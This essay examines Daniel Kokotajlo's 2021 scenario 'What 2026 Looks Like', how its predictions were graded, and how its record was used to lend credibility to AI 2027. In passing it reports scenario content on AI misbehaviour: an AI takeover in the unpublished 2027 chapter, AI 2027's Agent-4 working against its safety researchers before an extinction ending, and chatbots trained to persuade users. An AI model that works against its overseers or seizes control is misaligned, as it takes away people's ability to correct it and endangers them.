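# "What 2026 Looks Like" as the forerunner of AI 2027 and a credential for it

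## The 2021 scenario and the sequel it promised

*What 2026 looks like* (2021) is a fictional history of artificial intelligence from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo published it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published AI 2027, a longer scenario in which AI systems come to do most AI research during 2027 and overtake humans at every task. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Alexander, a widely read blogger, called the 2021 post the "prequel" to AI 2027 and said its accuracy made him optimistic that the new forecast might hold up too. How much the 2021 post supports AI 2027 depends on what Kokotajlo included in it and where he stopped.

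### A workshop exercise

In the summer of 2021, the leading public language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced the year before. A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. People got useful work out of GPT-3 by writing an opening, or prompt, that a good answer would follow, a practice they called prompt programming. ChatGPT, which made chatbots familiar to the general public, was almost 16 months away.

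Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes of advanced AI. He and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, organised an online "Vignettes Workshop" for 25 and 26 June 2021. In his announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), he asked participants to write plausible future histories, read one another's, attack the implausible parts and revise. One of his sample objections was that the US government would surely do something at that point. *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), the version for LessWrong readers, told them they didn't need literary merit or realistic views. Kokotajlo wrote the first half of his own story during the workshop and the second half, which he found harder, in the weeks after it.

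### How he wrote it

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then treated it as if it had really happened and asked what 2023 would look like. He did the same for 2024, 2025 and 2026. His standard was that he should know of no equally detailed trajectory that was clearly more plausible. This kind of forecast, a single detailed story in which each period depends on the last, is called a scenario forecast.

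Most forecasters work differently. They take separate events and attach a date and a probability to each, for example a 30% chance that some model passes some test by the end of 2024. Anyone can later check whether about 30% of the events with that figure came true. A scenario contains no such figures, and as a whole it is nearly certain to be wrong. Its probability is that of the first chapter, multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on:

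P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × … × P(2026 | 2022–2025)

If each of the five chapters had a 50% chance of coming true given the ones before it, the whole story would have about a 3% chance. The real figure is much lower because every chapter makes many claims. To score the story, a reader has to divide it into separate predictions after the fact. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) found 35 predictions in the first three chapters, and its author graded 19 of them totally correct.

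Kokotajlo knew this had a drawback, and in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he described scenarios as a complement to the usual kind of forecasting, not a substitute. His reasons for writing them had changed little since the 2021 post. Writing out a concrete case can show its author that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. Serious discussion of AI relied on abstractions such as "multipolar" and "unipolar" outcomes (many powerful actors, or one), and people who used the same words could be imagining quite different futures. He also distrusted ordinary fiction as a guide, because a novelist usually picks the ending first and arranges the plot to reach it, whereas real events run forwards. The nearest thing to what he wanted was a set of stories by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about how AI might end in disaster,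 but they had no dates or numbers.

The numbers in his own story came largely from trends. He started with the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of computing costs, but assumed that costs would fall and algorithms improve about 50% faster than she expected in the near term, while companies would spend a little less. A training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 therefore costs ten million in the 2025 chapter. Better algorithms and data reduce the cost by a factor of ten, and cheaper computing reduces it by another ten.

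### The story, year by year

In the story, GPT-3 is obsolete by the end of 2022. The big companies have models of about the same size that handle images and video as well as text, and they train these further to make chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic. Programmers start to combine many model calls, or many models, to work on one task. Kokotajlo called these arrangements bureaucracies; engineers today would usually call them agent frameworks or scaffolds. His example was an assistant that hears "Buy me a USB stick" and passes the order to a smaller bureaucracy for shopping.

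In the scenario, size and hype dominate 2023. The largest models have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Revenue covers the training cost within a year or so, although most of the new apps start-ups build on them do not work yet.

Models then stop growing for a while, and in 2024 the hype begins to fade. Some bureaucracies have a model write running "notes-to-self", with each step feeding the next. Researchers now use the term "chain of thought" for working steps that a model writes for itself before it answers. In the story it disappoints, because the model gets distracted and drifts into gibberish. Propaganda also becomes central in this chapter. Russia uses language models to produce more of it at lower cost, political campaigns train models on polling data to shift opinion, and companies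 reward their chatbots for talking users into "better views".

The scenario's milestone for 2025 is that AI systems learn to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Developers do this by placing a language model inside a bureaucracy and training the whole arrangement with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. Bigger models have gone out of fashion, and researchers are excited about letting models "run longer" before they answer. This idea is now familiar as inference scaling, which means getting better answers by giving a model more computation when it is used, without training a larger one.

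The same technique produces the working AI assistants of 2026. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly and the stock market is "going crazy" over AI companies, but world economic growth has not sped up. The internet has split into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. A long final passage describes chatbots that learn to talk about their feelings and desires in whatever way their training rewards, while nobody can tell whether they have any. In 2026, Kokotajlo told Collier that he felt good about his prediction of assistants but had basically missed on propaganda.

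He also told her how he had arrived at the technical sequence. Once models could predict text well, the obvious next step was to train them to generate it, which yields chatbots. The next steps were to train them to write at length before answering, and then to have several agents call on one another and review one another's work. This reasoning explains the order of the steps much better than their dates, about which he said he "kind of got lucky".

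### What he did not claim

Kokotajlo warned in the 2021 post that he had to make up a good deal of the story, that the exercise made it "painfully obvious" how little he knew about the future, and that he had several times kept a development he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. He fully expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

He challenged anyone who later saw the divergence as a sign of poor judgment to first show a scenario of their own from 2021. If it was as detailed as his and more accurate, he would "bow deeply in respect".

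The demand for equal detail is fair, since a vague story is much harder to prove wrong. For instance, a reader commented on the workshop announcement with a short vignette in which AI mass-produces convincing ideologies, research institutions fill up with ideologues, neighbours fight small civil wars, and the technology is finally lost. It reflects Kokotajlo's worry about persuasion, but it has no dates and hardly anything to grade. However, few people wrote dated, year-by-year scenarios in 2021, so few critics could meet his condition, and his admirers have little to compare the post with when they call it exceptional.

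### The missing 2027 chapter

Kokotajlo meant the post as a first instalment. He wrote that he was publishing the years 2022 to 2026 to get feedback for the later ones, and that he would continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." (the singularity is when technological change becomes too fast to follow). He never published the rest.

Soon after ChatGPT's release, he explained why in a comment under the post. As the story developed, an AI takeover seemed imminent, and it happens in his unfinished draft of 2027. He had found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, wanted the earlier chapters online first, and did not get around to finishing. The takeoff of AI progress also begins in the 2027 chapter, and he expected it to reach the singularity by about 2028 or 2029. When he wrote the story, his median for advanced AI was "something like 2029".

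On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he said more bluntly that he had "chickened out" at 2027, when "the automation loop was starting to take off", and had deleted the last chapter. He meant the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The two accounts differ slightly, as he left a draft unfinished in one and deleted a chapter in the other, but they agree on the year and the reason. Both are his own recollections. The published text confirms that he planned to continue to the singularity or to extinction, but it gives no date for either. However, he had publicly named 2027 more than two years before AI 2027 appeared, so he cannot have adjusted the memory to suit the sequel.

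A median of 2029 is consistent with a story that puts the takeover in 2027. The median is the year by which a forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely to have happened, while the mode, or modal year, is the single most likely year. If someone gives an event a 15% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027 and 15% in 2028, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over the following decades, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2028. Forecasts about AI often have this lopsided shape, because delays can be very long and there is a limit to how early anything can come. A story that takes the most plausible next step each time will tend to run ahead of its author's median, because no particular delay is likely enough to be included. Kokotajlo blurred this distinction when he reposted the story on another forum the next day as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021). There was a gap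 again when AI 2027 came out in 2025. His median had moved to 2028 by then, while 2027 remained his modal year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025).

He also used the comment to correct his readers. He thought many people who expected advanced AI to take 20 years or more had found the story about right without noticing that such a 2026 would be strong evidence that something drastic was close. He invited them to name any ability crucial for speeding up AI research, or for a takeover, that the story did not already show in at least a weak but fast-growing form.

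The first reply partly supported Kokotajlo's view of his audience. Its writer expected human-level AI in the mid-2030s and the real upheaval in the 2050s or 2060s, and thought it practically impossible to build a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the sun, within eight years. Kokotajlo asked for disagreements about the period up to 2026. The reader offered none, and the thread became a long argument about the thermodynamics of dismantling Mercury.

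Still, the text gave readers who expected slow progress some grounds for their view. In the 2025 chapter, AI systems are not smart enough to contribute helpful new ideas to safety research, and the one good idea that someone reports is "probably just luck". The 2026 chapter describes assistants, games, propaganda and chatbot personalities, but not machines doing AI research. The closest thing to a feedback loop in the published text is AI that helps design chips, an effect Kokotajlo described as small but growing. A reader could accept all of this and still doubt that the next chapter had to contain an intelligence explosion. The ability to originate good research is a reasonable answer to Kokotajlo's challenge, though he might reply that it was already on its way.

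The published chapters therefore end just before the part that people dispute. Checking them against events tests how well Kokotajlo extrapolated the size, cost and use of language models and guessed what engineers would try next. It does not test the step from useful assistants to AI systems that drive their own improvement, which he had drafted but not published. AI 2027 is mainly about that step. Lifland, one of its co-authors, said on AXRP, an interview podcast about AI risk, that the team wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that played events "all the way through" (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

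Kokotajlo arrived at the year 2027 in his 2021 draft, before events had borne out any of his predictions, so he did not base it on their success. He drew it from the same trends he used for the chapters on 2022 to 2026. In his comment, he called those trends the skeleton of the story and the rest "flesh on those bones".

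## From the post to OpenAI and the AI Futures Project, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, the company behind GPT-3, as a governance researcher. AI governance concerns the rules and policies that companies and governments use to manage the technology. He stayed for about two years, and when he left he became much better known than the 2021 post had made him.

### Why OpenAI hired him

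Alexander has implied that the post got Kokotajlo the job. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he described how closely events had followed the post, wrote "I wasn't the only one who noticed", and said in the next sentence that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later. Neither Kokotajlo nor OpenAI appears to have publicly confirmed this connection. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024), a profile in the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, covers his move to OpenAI but doesn't mention the post. In 2026, Collier went through the post with Kokotajlo year by year, and the hiring did not come up.

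The idea is still plausible. Specialists noticed the post quickly. An issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, linked to *What 2026 looks like* one week after publication, and an issue of the Forecasting Newsletter did so on 1 September 2021. Kokotajlo has recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, told him at the time that the post seemed about right. His job at OpenAI also resembled the post. The organisers of National Whistleblower Day describe it as "scenario planning" in a short biography of him.

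However, Kokotajlo had other qualifications besides the post. He already studied the risks of advanced AI for a living, and some people followed his views independently of the post. Alexander said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had written about Kokotajlo's opinions before he knew the post existed. OpenAI may have wanted Kokotajlo for his thinking about AI in general, of which the post was one example.

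OpenAI can hardly have hired Kokotajlo because the post had proved accurate. If Alexander's "a year later" is right, it hired him around August 2022, months before the end of the period covered by the post's first chapter. ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Two other developments that Kokotajlo had foreseen also came late that year, well before he expected them. The US restricted chip exports to China, which he had put in mid-2024, and an AI system played Diplomacy at a human level, which he had put in 2025. Anyone who checked the post at the end of 2022 might have concluded that he was good at predicting what would happen but expected it too late.

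A reader in 2022 could therefore admire the post's detail and plausibility, but had very little evidence of whether it was accurate. OpenAI's staff could not have noticed then that Kokotajlo had "got it all right". Alexander wrote his account in 2025, after the post had earned a reputation for accuracy.

### Forecasts inside the company

At OpenAI, Kokotajlo kept writing about the future, in detailed internal reports on how the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) might unfold, according to a New York Times article by Kevin Roose that also ran in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). AGI is a loose term for AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work.

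Outsiders cannot grade internal reports, so Kokotajlo's public record as a scenario writer has a gap of more than three and a half years, from August 2021 to April 2025. If he wrote other detailed forecasts in that time, the public cannot count them for or against him.

Alexander also wrote that OpenAI limited how far Kokotajlo could speculate in public, just before noting that the promised sequel never appeared. Such limits would not be surprising. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Miles Brundage, who led an OpenAI team that advised on preparing for AGI, complained when he left of increasingly restrictive limits on his published research.

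But OpenAI's limits only partly explain the missing sequel. Kokotajlo had perhaps a year between publishing the post and joining the company, and he did not finish the 2027 chapter in that time either. He was already working there when he commented under the post that the chapter had been hard to write and led to an AI takeover. So whatever the company's rules were, he could still say publicly where he thought things were heading, at least in a short comment on an old post.

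In the same comment, he said his timelines (his estimates of when advanced AI would arrive) had become somewhat shorter since 2021, mostly because of public information rather than things he had seen inside OpenAI. He still referred people to the 2021 post when they asked what he expected to happen.

This helps anyone deciding how much weight to give his forecasts. If he had changed his mind mainly because of company secrets, readers couldn't have checked his reasoning, so they would have had to trust him. By his own account, they mostly didn't need to. But this also means that his inside knowledge had added little to his forecast by then. He wrote the comment soon after ChatGPT was released and worked at OpenAI for more than a year afterwards, so it doesn't show how much he learned there later.

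### Leaving without signing

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He wrote on his LessWrong profile, which Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quoted, that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". In August, he told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained. He thought people were giving up one by one as the company concentrated on products, rather than coordinating their departures.

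He has also described how hard it was to dissent while he worked there. In a comment collected in *All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that AI companies had made it "cool to race forward" and uncool to say that doing so had a good chance of killing everyone. He thought peer pressure and money affected even people who believed they were immune.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that included a non-disparagement clause. Employees who signed could never criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained the document, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted her description of it.

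Kokotajlo refused. TIME put the equity at about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion about compensating him, started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that giving it up reduced his family's net worth by at least 85%. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He still had to keep the company's secrets under an agreement he had signed when he joined.

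A year later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the decision had been close. Some of his friends had signed the document on their last day without reading it, and never noticed the clause. He and his wife noticed it, consulted friends and took legal advice. The best argument for signing was that he could criticise OpenAI anyway, because the company would not dare to enforce the clause. But he thought superintelligence would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and he asked himself whether the extra money was what he would want afterwards. He was frightened throughout, above all of accidentally breaking the law.

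Kokotajlo expected a small news story and some sympathy from people who worry about AI. Instead there was an uproar, and OpenAI's own employees supported him. The company told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

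### A second reputation

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and they asked for a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI. Researchers would be able to raise concerns anonymously and without reprisals, and companies would accept open criticism from their own staff. Kokotajlo and Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, later made more specific proposals for transparency and whistleblower protection at the companies building the most advanced systems. They discussed these proposals in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the interview podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host listed the 2021 post next to their article as further reading.

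The general public mostly learned of Kokotajlo through his resignation. TIME put him on its list in September 2024 without mentioning the post. When Luisa Rodriguez introduced him on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, she mentioned AI 2027 and the agreement he had refused, but not his earlier forecast. He now had a reputation as an insider who had left on principle, which did not depend on whether the predictions in the 2021 post were right.

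Alexander said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it is hard to trust anyone in AI because so many of them profit from the hype. But Kokotajlo had tried to give up millions of dollars to say what he believed, which Alexander took as an "incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence". When asked to help with AI 2027, Alexander felt he could not say no.

The refusal is good evidence of Kokotajlo's honesty, because he had reason to think it would lose him the money, even though he got to keep it. It is much weaker evidence of his competence as a forecaster. He minded the prospect of losing the money less because he expected superintelligence within a few years, and someone who sincerely but wrongly expected the same would have had the same reason to refuse. His two years at OpenAI did teach him how a leading AI company works from the inside, which helps when he writes about one, but the confidentiality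 agreement prevents him from showing readers most of what he learned.

In their summary of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and his co-authors listed "experience at OpenAI" and "previous forecasting successes" among the things that had informed the scenario. A user called Manuel copied the summary to the Effective Altruism Forum.

### The AI Futures Project

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, to write the sequel he had promised in 2021. Its exact founding date is unclear, but Alexander wrote that work on the scenario began in the summer of 2024.

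Roose reported that Kokotajlo first teamed up with Eli Lifland, an AI researcher with his own record of forecasting world events. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, a leading team of competitive forecasters, and ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, a policy research institute. Forecasting competitions score probabilities for separate events, so judging his record, unlike judging the 2021 post, does not depend on how generously a reader interprets a story. His record gave the project a claim to forecasting skill that was independent of Kokotajlo's.

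Thomas Larsen had directed the Center for AI Policy, a group that advised US policymakers. Romeo Dean led a student group on AI safety at Harvard and specialised in AI hardware. Jonas Vollmer, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested early in Anthropic, also joined the team, although AI 2027 does not list him among its five authors. Alexander joined last, in October 2024, as a part-time volunteer who helped with the writing and publicity. He has said he can't take credit for the forecast itself, which was a "giant, giant spreadsheet" when he first saw it.

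Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 post alone, but the new team spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions before Alexander helped turn them into a narrative. Lifland said on AXRP that the team hoped a story would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument, and that more people would read it to the end.

The post's link to this project is much better documented than its link to the job at OpenAI. Roose wrote in The Star that after a number of the predictions had come true, Kokotajlo decided that such forecasts were worth making and that he had a talent for them. This is Roose's paraphrase, but Kokotajlo said something similar on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said the post had got "a bunch of stuff wrong" but had held up well overall and "inspired me to try again and do a better version of it".

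Kokotajlo had intended to write a sequel as early as August 2021, before he had any results to encourage him. He dropped the plan, but the post's success gave him a reason to return to it, and by the summer of 2024 he no longer had an employer to limit what he published.

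## How the 2021 post was graded and used to present AI 2027

On 24 February 2025, a LessWrong user published a grading of the 2021 post, having spent about an hour on his scores. Less than six weeks later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) linked to the grading as evidence that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had "held up well".

### The scores

For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, the grader went through the chapters on 2022, 2023 and 2024 and noted every statement he could reasonably treat as a prediction. He then gave each one two scores, using a system that the research group Arb had devised to assess famous futurists. Correctness runs from 0 (clearly wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (clearly right). Difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

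- 1: most people knew it already
- 2: experts broadly agreed on it
- 3: a guess, but in line with existing trends
- 4: ahead of the trend, or unusually specific
- 5: real foresight, with no trend to extrapolate

He relied mostly on intuition and sometimes did a quick web search. The yearly figures below are his, and the bottom row and last column are calculated from them.

| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Mean correctness (0 to 2) |
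|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

Just over half of the predictions were fully right. This surprised the grader, because Kokotajlo had offered his story as one way things might go, not as a list of forecasts. The share that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, and five of the seven clear misses are in the 2024 chapter.

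Three predictions impressed the grader most: that in 2023 companies would earn back the cost of training their models within about a year, that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024, and that the largest training run by then would use about 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps counted to measure computing.

The grader thought two other predictions for 2024 were furthest off. Kokotajlo had expected the hype to fade as chatbots ran out of new users, and the chip shortage to ease as manufacturers opened lots of new factories. The grader found seven new factories between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips that matter for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

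He also had the impression that Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on social ones and slightly underestimated what AI would be able to do. When a reader asked Kokotajlo what he would now change in the chapters for 2025 and 2026, he said mainly that he would put less emphasis on video games.

The grader reported an average correctness of 1.43 and an average "smartness" (correctness multiplied by difficulty) of 3.37. Arb had given the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov 0.82 and 2.50. The grader called this comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo at most three and a half.

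Dividing average smartness by average correctness gives the average difficulty of the predictions each man got right, with a full hit counting twice as much as a near miss. It is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. By the grader's marks, then, Kokotajlo's typical success lay between expert consensus and a speculative guess that was on trend. All his clear misses had a difficulty of 3 or more, so he was less reliable on the harder claims, which are the ones that distinguish a good forecaster from a well-informed reader.

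### Problems with the grading

Two totals in the grader's summary are wrong. It lists 8 predictions as partly right and 6 as wrong, but his yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. A commenter noticed this and concluded that the overall total should be 37, but the yearly figures add up to 35. The summary's totals for all categories add up to 33, the number of predictions the grader had found before a language model pointed out two more. He may have added those two to the yearly figures and forgotten to update the totals.

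The average correctness of 1.43 doesn't match the table either. Nineteen full hits and nine partial ones make 47 points, and 47/35 is 1.34. Reaching 1.43 would take 50 points. The difference is small, and Kokotajlo's average remains far above Asimov's.

A more serious difficulty is that the grader has to decide what counts as a prediction. He turned the sentence "The hype is building" into "In 2022, the hype is building", a prediction that is hard to get wrong. He also had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, do the same task. It listed 29 predictions, of which he accepted 23, and it missed some passages. On the predictions for 2022 and 2023, its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale with a maximum of 2. The model couldn't search the web and its knowledge ended in October 2023, so its errors probably explain much of this disagreement. But two careful people could also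 divide the story into different predictions and get different percentages.

They could disagree about the outcomes too. In 2026, Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that he had been wrong to expect no substantially bigger models in 2024, since companies did train some, and Kokotajlo agreed. The grader had named the same prediction as one of the best. The grader's evidence on the size of training runs originally included a model that used 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the predicted amount. He replaced it with Grok-2, which used about 3 × 10²⁵, after a commenter suggested it. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, which came out in 2023, used 2 × 10²⁵, so Grok-2 was bigger, but whether it was "substantially" bigger is a matter of judgment.

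Even the 2022 chapter, which scored best, is open to argument. It begins with the prediction that GPT-3 is "finally obsolete". In the comments on *What 2026 looks like*, a reader objected that this hadn't quite happened. Kokotajlo replied that there was hardly any reason to still use the original GPT-3, but admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

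The grading that the AI 2027 website later used as evidence was not fully independent, though *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) calls it an "independent evaluation". The grader changed several correctness scores after showing a draft to Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027 who was already working on it with Kokotajlo. Lifland hadn't reviewed every prediction carefully and did not endorse all the scores. Adam Binksmith, who also commented on the draft, was one of AI 2027's reviewers. The grader was open about this help, and Lifland's comments could as easily have lowered scores as raised them.

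Nardo also found that the technical forecasts held up and that most of the political and cultural ones did not, so the broad pattern doesn't depend on one person's marks. For example, the 2024 chapter refers to "Harris' election", but Kamala Harris lost to Donald Trump. Collier confirmed the revenue prediction, noting that OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $2 billion by the end of 2023. She also pointed out that nearly all the new chip factories were late and that the chip shortage had got worse. Kokotajlo accepted that he had been too optimistic about factories. He denied that he generally expected things to happen too fast, saying that he had, if anything, underestimated how widely people would use AI.

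### What AI 2027 depicts and how its authors made it

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for the leading American developers. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito but bungle many other tasks. OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and concentrates on models that are good at AI research, and by 2026 these make its research 50% faster. China begins to nationalise its AI research, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model. A month later OpenBrain has a system that programs better than any human engineer, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By the autumn a successor, Agent-4, makes a year of progress every week.

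OpenBrain's safety researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and the news leaks. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using it, and the story splits on their decision. In the "race" ending they keep using Agent-4 and humanity dies out, and in the "slowdown" ending they hold back and things go better.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done with his 2021 post, but they did far more work. After reaching an ending, they scrapped the draft and started over. They wrote the race ending first and added the hopeful one later. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which groups act out the arrival of AGI, and on comments from more than 100 people. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page instead gives "more than a dozen" exercises and hundreds of reviewers.

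The exercises begin in April 2027, before nearly everything that makes AI 2027 alarming. The team explains that April 2027 is the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

AI 2027's authors invited people to disagree and offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. This was a fairer challenge than the one in the 2021 post, which only someone who had written a scenario in 2021 could take up.

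AI 2027 reached a far larger audience than most forecasts do. According to 80,000 Hours, about a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and video adaptations had millions of views. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

AI 2027 is also easier to grade than the 2021 post because it includes many measurable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that progress on these measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from new outside estimates that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. None of these results existed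 when AI 2027 launched, and the 2021 post was then the only published scenario by which anyone could judge Kokotajlo.

### The four successes on the website

The summary of AI 2027 mentions "previous forecasting successes" only in passing. Kokotajlo's short biography on the site links the words "held up well" to the LessWrong grading. In explaining why such a scenario is worth writing, AI 2027 describes the 2021 post as a "lower-effort" attempt that "got many things wrong" but was "surprisingly successful" overall. It lists four of the post's successes and none of its errors.

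| Success named on the site | Wording and chapter in the 2021 post | What happened | Already in view in August 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Models write "notes-to-self", with disappointing results (2024) | OpenAI's o1 made it work well in September 2024 | Partly: some users already prompted GPT-3 to work in steps |
| Inference scaling | Developers make models "run longer" before they answer (2025) | It arrived with o1 | Known from game-playing programs, but hardly tried with language models |
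| Sweeping AI chip export controls | A "full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs (2024) | The US imposed the controls in October 2022 | Yes: the US had tariffs on Chinese goods and restricted chip sales to Huawei |
| $100 million training runs | The biggest models cost "hundreds of millions of dollars" (2023) | Costs had passed $100 million by 2023 | Yes, as a trend in Cotra's forecast |

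All four are in the post, and Kokotajlo published it more than a year before ChatGPT. But the website's wording makes his forecast look more accurate than the original does. He foresaw chain of thought as a technique, but in his 2024 chapter it works much worse than people had hoped, even after extra training. In reality, it became the basis of OpenAI's best models that year. A few months later, the grader was using such a model, with its reasoning effort set to "high". The claim that Kokotajlo predicted the "rise" of chain of thought is true only if one reads the 2024 and 2025 chapters together.

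The 2021 post has one sentence on export controls, and the website added the word "sweeping." Kokotajlo expected an existing conflict to get worse, and it did, about two years sooner than he thought. The website weakened the prediction about training runs, however, by changing "hundreds of millions" to $100 million, which real costs had clearly passed.

Inference scaling is the most impressive of the four, because developers in 2021 were competing to build larger models. Kokotajlo predicted it only a few months later than it happened. When Collier asked whether anyone was working on bureaucracies at the time, Kokotajlo said he didn't remember. Most of his successful predictions used information available to anyone who followed the field closely, but very few people combined it into a sequence of events with dates.

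The team page describes the post as a forecast "for 2022–2026 that held up well", which goes further than the evidence available in April 2025. Most of 2025 and all of 2026 were still to come, and the grading had stopped at 2024.

### How others retold the record

Alexander's version was the most enthusiastic. On Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right." He qualified this at the start of the next paragraph ("Okay, not literally all"), listing the wrong dates for export controls and Diplomacy and the predicted propaganda that never came. He left out the chip factories, the fading hype and the disappointing notes-to-self. He also wrote that the post came two years before ChatGPT, but the gap was under 16 months. The error makes the post look more impressive than it was, although it would be remarkable with either date. He did remind readers that the predictions for mid-2025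 to 2026 could not yet be judged, and wrote that the team had "no illusions" about getting as lucky again.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Alexander said Kokotajlo had got the five years "almost exactly right", and compared the post to a ChatGPT summary of recent history with a couple of hallucinations. Kokotajlo said Alexander was "hyping up a little bit too much". Alexander suggested that listeners read the post and decide who was right. The LessWrong grading, published six weeks earlier, supports Kokotajlo's view that Alexander was overstating the post's accuracy.

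Roose was more restrained. In his New York Times column, which The Star reprinted, he wrote only that "a number of" the predictions had "proved prescient", which is accurate but doesn't tell readers how many had failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had commented on AI 2027 before its release, called the post "remarkably accurate given the difficulty level of such predictions". The qualification matters because getting half of a detailed story right is excellent by the standards of scenario forecasts, but a reader who sees only "remarkably accurate" will probably imagine a much higher proportion.

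A video that 80,000 Hours made about AI 2027, which Rodriguez played at the start of her interview with Kokotajlo, leaves out almost all of the caveats. Its narrator, Aric Floyd, lists nearly the same successes as the website, but includes the rise of chatbots instead of inference scaling. He doesn't mention that the post got many things wrong. He tells viewers that Kokotajlo is known for being "very early and very right", and that this is why the world "sat up and listened" to AI 2027.

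## Whether the earlier record makes AI 2027 more credible

The 2021 post brought AI 2027 at least some readers it would not otherwise have had. The blogger christyjestin (2025) would normally have "laughed at and completely ignored" such a forecast, and read it only because Kokotajlo had made similar predictions in 2021. The blogger thought those predictions were prescient but often slightly off in timing or detail, and errors of that size could matter a great deal in a forecast of AGI within two years. A good record is a sensible reason to read a forecaster's next work, but it is harder to say how much it should raise confidence that the new forecast is right.

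### What insiders already expected

In 2025, a reader of the 2021 post asked Kokotajlo where his advantage had come from. The reader had found the post remarkably prescient but thought AI 2027 was ordinary, close to what well-informed people already expected. But the reader had known little about AI in 2021, and the post may have seemed just as ordinary then to the few people who followed the field closely. If Kokotajlo had done well mainly by following AI early, his advantage would have shrunk by 2025, when many people were following it.

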